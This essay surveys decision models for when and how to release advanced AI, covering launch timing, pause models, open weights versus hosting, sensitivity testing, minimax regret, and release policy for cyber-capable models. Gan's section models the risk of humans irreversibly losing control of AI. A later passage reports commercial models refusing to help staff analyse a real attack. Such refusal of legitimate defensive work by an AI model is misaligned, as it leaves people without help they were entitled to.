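Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people bought self-driving cars, how quickly those cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. In most scenarios, selling self-driving cars early saved more lives in the short term. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives than selling early, and at best saved about as many.

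This result depends on self-driving cars being safer per mile than human drivers from the first day of sale, and on their improving with driving data, so that selling them early also makes them safer sooner. AI developers can expect something similar when failures are small, frequent and easy to correct, because use then provides the data needed to correct them. The argument is much weaker if a single failure could be a catastrophe. Early cars can cause many crashes and still save lives on balance, but what a developer learned from a mass-casualty attack in the first month would not make the attack acceptable.

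Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and she thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose a backlash in the first scenario would mean none of the 1.1 million lives were saved, and suppose no backlash could happen in the second. Selling early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash were above 47%. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a company that makes self-driving vehicles, and says he had no influence on the report.

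### How much risk to accept at launch

Some launches may happen only once. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of this case, which Bostrom cites among the earlier work on timing. Binder weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of waiting, when humanity remains exposed to disasters that a safe superintelligence could prevent, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

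Let b be the yearly background risk of extinction, and s the chance that a launch at time t would go well. The chance that humanity survives until t and then launches successfully is

e^(−bt) × s.

Waiting raises this product as long as s grows by a proportion greater than b each year. The best time to launch is when that growth rate has slowed to b.

If the background risk is b a year and safety work reduces the launch risk by a fraction g each year, waiting stops being worthwhile when the launch risk has fallen to roughly b / (b + g). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. A government that expects a war and puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch when the launch risk is about 9%, even though a failed launch would kill everyone else too.

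### Bostrom's optimal delays

Unlike the go/no-go model behind the 97% figure, Bostrom's timing model lets people choose the launch date. They die at a rate of 2.5% a year before a launch and 0.07% a year after a successful one, and safety work cuts the launch risk by a fixed fraction each year. Average remaining life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

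where m₀ and m₁ are the two death rates and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year).

Bostrom's formula is almost the same as Binder's, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's threshold is 19%, compared with about 1% in the example above. His threshold is higher because about one person in forty dies each year in his model, while the risk of extinction during a year of waiting is much smaller. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so someone who cares mainly about future generations should use the extinction risk instead, and wait longer.

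Bostrom calculates the best delay for a range of initial risks and rates of safety progress. These are some of his results, without discounting:

| Fall in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
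| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. In a year of waiting, 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so 1.25% of people lose their chance of a long life. If the risk falls by 1% a year, from 50% to 49.5%, waiting saves only 0.5% of people, which isn't enough. If it falls by 10%, waiting saves 5%, which is clearly worthwhile. If it falls by 90%, the risk is 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so a third year of waiting could save at most 0.5% of people, fewer than would die during it.

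Discounting later years of life can push the launch date either way. Bostrom's formulas give these waits for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer but no better | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Longer and twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Longer and ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If a launch would only make life longer, most of the benefit is centuries away. Discounting shrinks that benefit but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying in a failed launch, so people should wait longer. If life would also be much better, each year of waiting means losing a year of that better life in the near future, where discounting has little effect, so impatient people should launch sooner.

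Safety research probably doesn't progress at a constant rate. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that progress is fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes to hurry to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

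Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire that his formulas leave out. Work might move to less careful companies or countries. An early pause that seems pointless might make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. A temporary ban might become permanent. He is less worried about the leading developer voluntarily using its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, much shorter than most of the waits in his tables.

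### Pausing while AI is still improving

Bostrom's basic model treats an unlaunched system as harmless, but a company that pauses development usually keeps its existing AI systems running, and these can be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes this danger in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, researching safety and making its AI more capable.

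The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and proposals for slowing AI development. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and there is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during those months. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

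Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that none has happened yet. Monthly hazards add up, and a total of h gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−h), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total of 1.386. A pause stops the half of the hazard that comes from each step to a more capable model, but not the half that comes from having a model of a given capability in use.

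A month's pause is worth taking if the safety research done in that month removes more hazard from the future than the existing model adds while the company waits. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual pace removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, the net saving is

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117,

where 0.0861 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 8.3% a month and 0.00235 is the hazard from the first model. A one-month pause at the start would therefore cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

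In Gan's model, a year's pause would cut the probability to 40%, but this isn't independent evidence that pausing works. The AI Futures Project had estimated that strict safety rules would reduce the probability to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research to match that estimate.

The value of a pause falls as AI becomes more capable, and a pause begun after month 15.9 does more harm than good. By then the existing model is much more dangerous, and there is less future hazard left for research to remove. The turning point is month 16.7 if the company moves its development computing power to safety research, and month 14.8 if it uses everything to serve customers. These dates don't depend on the 75% figure, because lowering every hazard in the same proportion shrinks the benefit and the harm of a pause equally. If the probability of catastrophe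 were 10%, the first month would save only about 0.009, but the turning point would still be month 15.9.

Gan also tested Bostrom's suggestion to wait for the late stage before pausing, and found that waiting gains little in this model. The comparison uses a 12-month pause in which development computing power moves to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies to later models, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting immediately is negligible. If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe to 27% rather than 30%.

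A pause adds danger if the company learns nothing from it and then continues at the same pace. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the company could move through the most dangerous stages faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. These results assume that the danger of moving to a more capable model doesn't depend on how fast the company moves. If rapid jumps are more dangerous, faster development after the pause could cancel the reduction in risk.

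A regulator may want to cap the monthly risk and also limit the delay, so that rivals don't catch up. In the scenario, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap without any safety research, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, so the work takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits. Gan's own plan, which starts with a year devoted to safety research, needs research to be at least 69% as productive. At that level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The regulator would have to set both limits before anyone had measured how productive safety research is.

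### When a release cannot be undone

A developer that delays can still release its model later, and one that hosts its model can still withdraw it. Publishing the weights gives up both possibilities. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will too often choose actions they can't reverse, such as destroying a natural area, because the averages leave out the chance to learn something and change course.

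Suppose a developer is planning for ten half-year periods. Hosting its model brings a benefit of 1 per period. Publishing the weights brings 1.2, because users can also adapt the model and run it themselves. The model is bad with probability p, and a bad model does harm worth 20 in every period that people can use it. After one period, the developer finds out whether the model is bad. It can then withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights.

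Hosting a good model for ten periods is worth 10. Hosting a bad one is worth 1 − 20 = −19, because hosting ends after one period. Publishing is worth 12 if the model is good and 12 − 200 = −188 if it is bad. If p is the probability that the model is bad, the expected utilities are 10 − 29p for hosting and 12 − 200p for publishing, so hosting is better when p is above 2/171, or 1.17%.

| p | Hosted, withdrawn if bad | Hosted, never withdrawn | Open weights |
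|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.71 | 8 | 10 |
| 2% | 9.42 | 6 | 8 |
| 5% | 8.55 | 0 | 2 |

Hosting's advantage comes entirely from the power to withdraw the model. Without that power, publishing the weights would be better by 2 at every value of p. A developer that ignored the power to withdraw would publish whenever p was below 6%, since publishing would then have a positive value. At a p of 5%, it would choose publishing, worth 2, over hosting, worth 8.55.

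The developer can also host the model for one period and publish the weights only if the model proves good. This is worth 11.8 − 30.8p, which is better than publishing immediately whenever p is above 0.12%. The developer gives up only the 0.2 of extra benefit that open weights would have brought in the first period. But hosting might not reveal what would go wrong with open weights, because users can strip protections from published weights in ways they can't with a hosted model.

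The power to withdraw is worth less if the developer takes longer to discover the problem. If discovery takes two years instead of six months, hosting is better only when p is above 1.75%. If the developer never discovers it, publishing is always better on these scores. A stolen copy could also still do harm after the developer withdraws the model. If there is a 10% chance that thieves have taken a bad model's parameters by the time the developer withdraws it, the break-even probability rises to about 1.3%.

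Greater uncertainty makes being able to withdraw a model more valuable, even when the average harm stays the same. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of causing 4 units of harm per period and another has a 1% chance of causing 40. Publishing is worth 8 in both cases, but hosting is worth 8.70 for the first model and 9.51 for the second, because withdrawing a bad model prevents more harm when the harm is larger.

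Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, proves a similar result in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* for companies deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of a pilot or of waiting, because the company can still decide not to go ahead. It doesn't change the value of adopting immediately if that value rises linearly with future progress. Tewari also shows that a pilot is better than waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Limited access can likewise teach a developer more than delay if vetted users reveal problems that the developer's own tests would miss.

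A developer can lose more by waiting when it has rivals. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that standard theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI investment even though they acknowledge it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side has an incentive to move first. Such a race gives a developer a reason to release early, but it doesn't alone justify publishing the weights, since the developer can offer a hosted model just as quickly.

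## Testing whether the choice survives other assumptions, and which preference to ask for

In the running example, the developer has so far treated some guesses as fixed, such as that limited access brings 0.4 times the benefit of general access and 0.1 times the harm. A sensitivity test changes the inputs and checks whether the best option stays the same. If it does, the board can stop arguing about those inputs.

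### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test starts from a central case and varies one input at a time across its range, holding the others fixed. Suppose the central case has a probability of safeguard failure p = 1.5% and a harm score H = 100. Expected harm is then x = pH = 1.5, and limited access has the highest utility, at 0.25, compared with 0 for delay and −0.5 for general access.

| Input | Central value | Range | Best option |
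|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, p | 1.5% | 1% to 2% | Limited access throughout |
| Harm score, H | 100 | 20 to 200 | General access below 44, limited access above |
| Benefit of limited access | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Limited access throughout |
| Harm under limited access, as a share of H | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | Limited access below 0.27, delay above |

On this evidence, the board should discuss H and the harm a vetted group could do, rather than the other two. But that advice depends on the central case. If the central H were 40, general access would be best at the central p, but the choice would change once p rose above 1.67%, so the board would need to discuss p too.

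The test also misses the effect of changing two assumptions at once. Limited access would still be the best option if it brought only 0.2 of the benefit (worth 0.05), or if it did a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth (worth 0.1). If both were true, it would be worth −0.1 and the developer should delay.

### Mapping two inputs together

To catch combinations like this, the developer can vary two inputs at once and mark which option is best for each pair of values. A useful pair is expected harm and the share of it that remains under limited access. Mapping p against H adds nothing here, because only their product matters.

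| Share of harm under limited access | Limited access is best if x is between |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 and 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 and 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 and 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 and 1.33 |
| 0.4 or more | never |

The range disappears at 0.4 because limited access then results in at least as large a share of the harm as of the benefit. A developer who believes that determined attackers would get through vetting should therefore doubt limited access at any level of x.

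Each map varies two inputs and holds the rest fixed, so the number of maps grows quickly as inputs are added. Six inputs need 15 maps to cover every pair, and even those may not show a change in the choice that takes three inputs to produce.

### Sampling many inputs at once

Monte Carlo sampling draws a value for every input at random, finds the best option, and repeats this thousands of times. If the developer draws p and H evenly from their ranges and keeps the other two inputs at their central values, general access is best in about 15% of draws and limited access is best in the rest.

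Random draws can leave gaps, so when each run of a model is slow, the developer may prefer a space-filling design, which spreads a small number of runs evenly across the input ranges. For example, a Latin hypercube of 100 runs divides each input's range into 100 slices and uses each slice once. A full grid with five values for each of ten inputs would need almost 10 million runs. A space-filling design can still miss a small region where the choice changes.

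Large models may have dozens of inputs, most of which hardly matter. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to identify the important ones in relatively few runs of the model. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input in turn, and records how much the result moves at each step. Repeating this from other starting points shows whether an input's effect depends on where the analyst starts. With 30 inputs and ten starting points, the method takes 310 runs. In the running example, the result to track is limited access's lead over general access.

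| Change | Smallest effect on the lead | Largest effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| p from 1% to 2% | +0.14 | +1.9 |
| H from 20 to 200 | +1.26 | +3.42 |
| Benefit of limited access from 0.2 to 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Share of harm under limited access from 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.05 | −1.0 |

The benefit of limited access has the same effect whatever the starting values, while the effect of p depends heavily on H. Morris screening ranks inputs by how much they change the score, but an input can change the score a lot without changing which option is best. The ranking helps the analyst decide which inputs to sample carefully, and the analyst still has to do that sampling.

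The share of draws that an option wins depends on the distributions and ranges the developer chooses, so it is not the probability that the option is the right choice. The 15% for general access comes from drawing H evenly between 20 and 200. If the developer draws H evenly by ratio, so that it falls between 20 and 40 as often as between 100 and 200, general access wins 36% of draws from the same ranges. Widening the ranges can also change the share. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of AI that can be used in cyberattacks, and in that model controlled access won 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

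The share of draws an option wins also doesn't reflect how much it wins or loses by. For example, if p is 2% and H is 20 in 80% of draws and 200 in the rest, general access wins 80% of the draws, but its average utility is −0.12, against 0.29 for limited access. p and H may also rise together, because a developer that underestimates its system's abilities is likely to underestimate both. If they move in step from the bottom of their ranges to the top, general access wins 20% of draws instead of 15%, but its average utility falls from −0.65 to −0.8.

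### Changing the form of the model

All these tests change the numbers in the formula but keep the formula itself. The running example scores delay at 0, which assumes that the developer gains nothing by waiting. If repairs that need the system to stay closed were worth 0.3 to the developer's next decision, delay would score 0.3. It would then be the best option whenever x is above 1, and limited access would be best only when x is between 0.67 and 1. Sampling p and H with the original formula would not show this, however many samples were drawn.

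The shape of the utility function can matter even more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. He finds that it should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, until running the AI is no longer worth the risk.

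How fast utility rises with consumption depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When it is 1, a case economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
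|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With the same growth and the same yearly risk, a society with logarithmic utility should accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, and one with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 1-in-25 chance.

The answer in this model still depends on the inputs. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever its risk aversion. The answer is especially sensitive to the inputs under logarithmic utility. At a yearly risk of 1.25%, society should run the AI for 20 years and accept a total risk of 22%, and above 1.67% it should not start.

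In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, the economy grows faster permanently, and AI can also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
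| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption barely changes the answer, because utility has a ceiling. If being alive at today's consumption is worth 6 units, no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. A society that expected no other growth would therefore accept a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%. Jones attributes the difference from logarithmic utility to whether there is a ceiling, but it depends on how high the ceiling is. At a risk aversion of 1.01, the ceiling is 106 units and the answers are close to those for logarithmic utility. At 1.5, the limit for infinite consumption would be about 17%.

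The ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because they are measured in the same units as the risk of dying. Including them in the model can reverse the effect of another input. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate to give more weight to the future. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. An analyst who tested the discount rate in only one version would be wrong about its effect in the other.

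A model's form has no range to sample from, so this kind of test covers only the versions that somebody thought of. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety work lowers the risk, which the timing models of Bostrom and Gan include. It is also hard to tell which form is right. Jones doubts logarithmic utility partly because it would justify any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. That objection is reasonable, but someone who picks a utility function because its answers are cautious can't then cite those answers as independent evidence for caution.

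### Asking only what could change the choice

Sensitivity tests show which disagreements could change the choice, and the developer can then ask the board about one of them. In the running example, the best question is whether H is at least 67, the break-even harm at the lowest plausible p. If it is, limited access is the best option throughout the range, apart from ties at its two ends.

Few board members could answer that question directly, but the developer can ask them to choose between two options, as it did to get the original range for H. Anyone who would rather give nobody access for six months than give everyone access with a 1.5% chance of safeguard failure must think that H is at least 67.

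If the answer is no, the developer can ask whether the board would still choose general access over waiting at a 3% chance of failure. A yes means H is at most 33, which settles the choice in favour of general access. If H is between 33 and 67, more testing may be worthwhile.

With several objectives, the developer also has to choose which trade-off to ask about. Ha and Haddawy rank the remaining options separately on each objective and find the two objectives whose rankings disagree most. They ask how to trade one off against the other, merge the two into one objective, discard the options that are now dominated, and repeat. In the earlier example with three objectives, preventing misuse and protecting data both favour limited access, so the developer would learn little by asking about the trade-off between them. It should ask about the trade-off between either one and serving customers.

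Ha and Haddawy tested their rule on 500 randomly generated problems. On average, the first question it chose removed 89% as many options as the best possible question would have, compared with 65% for a question chosen at random. They call the rule only a heuristic, because the two objectives that conflict most may include one that the client hardly cares about. They suggest ignoring the rule when a client is reluctant to put a price on something like deaths and would find another trade-off easier.

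### Choosing when nobody can answer

If the board can't agree on an answer, or has to choose before it can discuss the question, it can use the minimax regret rule. An option's regret at a given value of x is the amount by which it falls short of the best option at that value. The board finds each option's largest regret over the range of x, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

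| Option | Regret at x = 0.2 | Regret at x = 0.67 | Regret at x = 1 | Regret at x = 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Limited access | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Delay | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The rule picks limited access. At worst, the developer would lose 0.42, the benefit of about two and a half months of general access. By wrongly choosing general access, the developer could lose 3, the benefit of eighteen months.

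Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, defend the rule for software that recommends products to people whose preferences are known only roughly. They argue that ranges are much easier to obtain than a believable probability for every possible set of preferences, and that the rule puts a firm limit on what the client can lose. They mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be forgoing and were not satisfied with favourable odds.

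A well-known objection is that the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the board has agreed that H is at most 60, so x is between 0.2 and 1.2. Limited access then has the smallest maximum regret. Now someone adds open weights as an option, with a benefit of 1.2 and an expected harm of 1.5x.

| Option | Utility at x = 0.2 | Utility at x = 1.2 | Largest regret without open weights | Largest regret with open weights |
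|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Limited access | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Open weights | 0.9 | −0.6 | – | 0.88 |

The rule now picks general access, even though nothing about general or limited access has changed and the rule doesn't pick open weights. The choice changes because limited access looks worse when compared with what open weights would bring if the system were safe. A manager who wanted general access could get it by adding an option that nobody intended to choose. The board can guard against this by listing only options it would really carry out, and by checking whether the choice changes when it removes each losing option.

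Another objection is that the rule is too cautious, because it gives full weight to the ends of the range however unlikely they are. In the running example, it picks general access if the highest plausible x is below 1.13 and limited access if it is above, so a single alarming scenario can decide the choice. Someone who takes probabilities seriously would say that the board should state how likely that scenario is and average over the range. Boutilier and colleagues report that the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the rule, could not give it a "categorical" defence. They reply that a few more questions usually shrink the regret to almost nothing. That works for H, which depends on what the board values, but not for p, because questioning the board can't reveal whether the protections hold.

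### Asking one question at a time

Boutilier and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure. The software finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If that regret is still too high, it asks the client a yes-or-no question that narrows one range, then recalculates and repeats. Each question is a standard gamble with its probability already fixed, so the client never has to state a utility as a number. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows stopping when further questions would be too burdensome.

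In the running example, the maximum regret starts at 0.42. If the board says that H is at least 67, it drops to zero and the questions end. If the board says no, limited access still has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.42, and the next question is whether H is at most 33. If it is, general access has zero regret. If not, the maximum regret for limited access falls to 0.3, and a board willing to risk losing less than two months' benefit could stop there.

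An alternative is to halve the widest range every time. The first question would then be whether H is at least 110. A yes would settle the choice, but a no would leave it open, with H anywhere between 20 and 110. Boutilier and colleagues compared this approach with one that asks only about the utilities of the currently recommended option and its strongest rival. They tested both on simulated customers in a car-rental problem with 62 billion possible combinations of features. Asking about the leading pair cut the largest regret from 18% of the best option's value to under 2% in 80 questions. Halving the widest range did much worse because it used up questions on cars that no agency offered.

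Real customers make mistakes, but the simulated ones always answered correctly. Boutilier and colleagues set aside the effects of wording, and they point out that their questions can never produce an inconsistent answer, because each one falls inside the range that earlier answers left open. The procedure would therefore never expose a mistake. If a board wrongly says that it would rather wait at a 1.5% chance of failure, the software drops every H below 67 and doesn't return to them. A board can check its answer with one redundant question in different words. On the earlier assumptions about money, an H of 67 is equivalent to about 33,000 deaths, so the developer could also ask whether a safeguard failure would be at least that bad. If the two answers conflict, the board should not treat either as firm.

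### When the model is detailed enough

A developer can always add another state, objective or range to its model, so it needs a reason to stop. Phillips, drawing on more than fifty years of advising organisations in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), calls a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. He judges that a model is requisite when building and testing it no longer gives the participants new intuitions. He first set out this test in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984).

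Phillips's first published case concerned a British manufacturer whose best-selling product, which brought in 70% of its revenue, had nearly killed a user. The managing director feared that the government would ban it, but for 11 months the board turned down proposals for a safer design. Phillips built a decision tree with the managers, and at the next meeting the directors tried out their own probabilities and profit figures. According to *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), they made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. That took three changes at once, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting, although the directors still disagreed about the figures.

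The board in the running example could do the same. In the central case, limited access is the best option. It remains the best if p falls to 1%, if H falls to 80, if limited access brings only 0.2 of the benefit, or if any two of these are true. If all three are true, general access is better, scoring 0.2 against 0.12 for limited access. The chair could then ask whether any member believes all three. If nobody does, the board can choose limited access without agreeing on any of the figures.

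Phillips later added a second sign that a model is requisite, which is that the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. Robb Wilmot, who ran the computer company ICL, had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframes. After he and Phillips had changed one assumption after another, Wilmot suddenly said, "OK, you can close the computer. Now I know what to do," though Phillips still doesn't know what he decided.

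Both signs describe the people building the model, so a group with a shared blind spot can show them even when its model is bad. Phillips's evidence is his own cases, without comparison groups, and most of them concern products and budgets, where a company can survive a mistake. The 1984 paper offers a partial safeguard, since it says a model is more likely to be adequate if its builders hold a variety of views and argue with each other. For an AI release, that means including someone who wants to delay and someone who doesn't work for the developer.

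## Two published models of releasing AI that can be used in cyberattacks

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Two preprints from July 2026 use rough numbers to work out how a developer should release such a model. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four release policies. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, examines how long defenders should have a model before attackers can get it.

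### Commey's actors and welfare function

Under Commey's controlled access policy, the developer hosts the model and admits only some users. Under early access, selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights up to two years later. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, or with few restrictions. The four policies do not include hosting the model for anyone to use. Commey assumes that controlled access reaches 18% as many defenders as open weights do.

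Commey's model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer restricts its AI system. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign system. Opportunistic attackers rarely go to that trouble, so their number depends on how easy the system is to get. Defenders can also look for substitutes, but Commey assumes they find them more slowly, at a rate of 0.70 a year compared with 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. These rates mean average waits of 1.43 and 1.05 years.

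Harm depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers can do with AI and what defenders can do, and it grows faster as the gap widens. Defenders become more effective as more of them take part, because different people look after different software. Opportunistic misuse adds further harm. The welfare of a policy is

discounted sum of (benefits − harm) − one-time loss,

where the one-time loss covers the lasting damage from weights that nobody can recall. The discount rate is 35% a year, so the first two years carry half the total weight.

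The last column below gives Commey's baseline results, and the other columns show what his inputs contribute to each.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from the gap | Opportunistic misuse | One-time loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for 1.72 years, then open weights | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
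| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Open weights, few restrictions | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

All the scores are negative because each includes harm that would occur anyway, so only the differences between them matter. Early access scores 0.045 higher than safeguarded open weights, a difference equal to about seven weeks of the latter's benefits. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

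Commey made up these inputs to illustrate the model, and changing some of them changes which policy is best. He assumes that safeguarded open weights bring benefits of 0.34 a year and controlled access only 0.08. If every policy brought 0.08, controlled access would be best, at −1.46 against −1.57 for early access. It would remain best until the extra benefits of the other policies reached about 22% of their baseline values. Controlled access would also be best if the one-time loss from publishing safeguarded weights were above about 1.17 instead of 0.38. That threshold equals roughly three and a half years of benefits from those weights and is higher than any value Commey tested, but a board that thinks published weights could contribute to a catastrophe might well choose a higher figure.

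### The substitution rate at which open release beats control

Controlled access delays both attackers and defenders, but it delays defenders for longer whenever attackers find substitutes for the model faster. At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers would have a substitute during 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.35), or 73%, of the discounted future, and defenders would have one during 67%. Restriction can still be the better policy, because it also keeps out opportunistic attackers and avoids the one-time loss.

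To find the point at which open release becomes better, Commey uses a simpler version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to the gap. Let λ be the attackers' substitution rate and ρ the discount rate. Let θ be the lead that controlled access would have if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute, divided by the harm those attackers would do if they had the capability from the start. Open release is better when λ / (λ + ρ), the share of the future in which attackers have a substitute anyway, is above θ. This happens when

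λ > ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 10 units of harm with the model, and controlled access would be 6 units better than open release if they could never get a substitute. Then θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.525 a year, so open release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If controlled access would be 8 units better, they would have to find one in less than about 9 months. If it would be more than 10 units better, no substitution rate is high enough to justify open release. If it would be worse than open release even without a substitute, open release is better at every rate. With the baseline inputs of the full model, safeguarded open weights are better than controlled access if attackers would find a substitute in less than about three years on average.

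If a hostile state already has an equally capable model, controlled access can't take it away. Releasing open weights is then better if the yearly gains to defence and other benefits exceed the added opportunistic misuse by more than ρ times the one-time loss. Controlled access can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused to process real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Commey notes that this was one incident and that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

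### Safeguards that attackers can remove

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will strip the safeguards from published weights, so safeguards only reduce opportunistic misuse. They also make the model somewhat less useful for legitimate work. Safeguarded weights are better than minimally restricted ones if

(misuse deterred − defensive work lost − other benefits lost) / ρ + reduction in one-time loss

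is above zero, with the first three terms measured per year. In the baseline, the safeguards prevent 1.10 units of misuse and reduce the one-time loss by 0.14. They cost 0.22 in weaker defence and 0.17 in other benefits, so the net gain is 0.84. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they would be worth having at anything above about 14%.

### The chance that defenders deploy in time

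Early access protects people only if defenders put better protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

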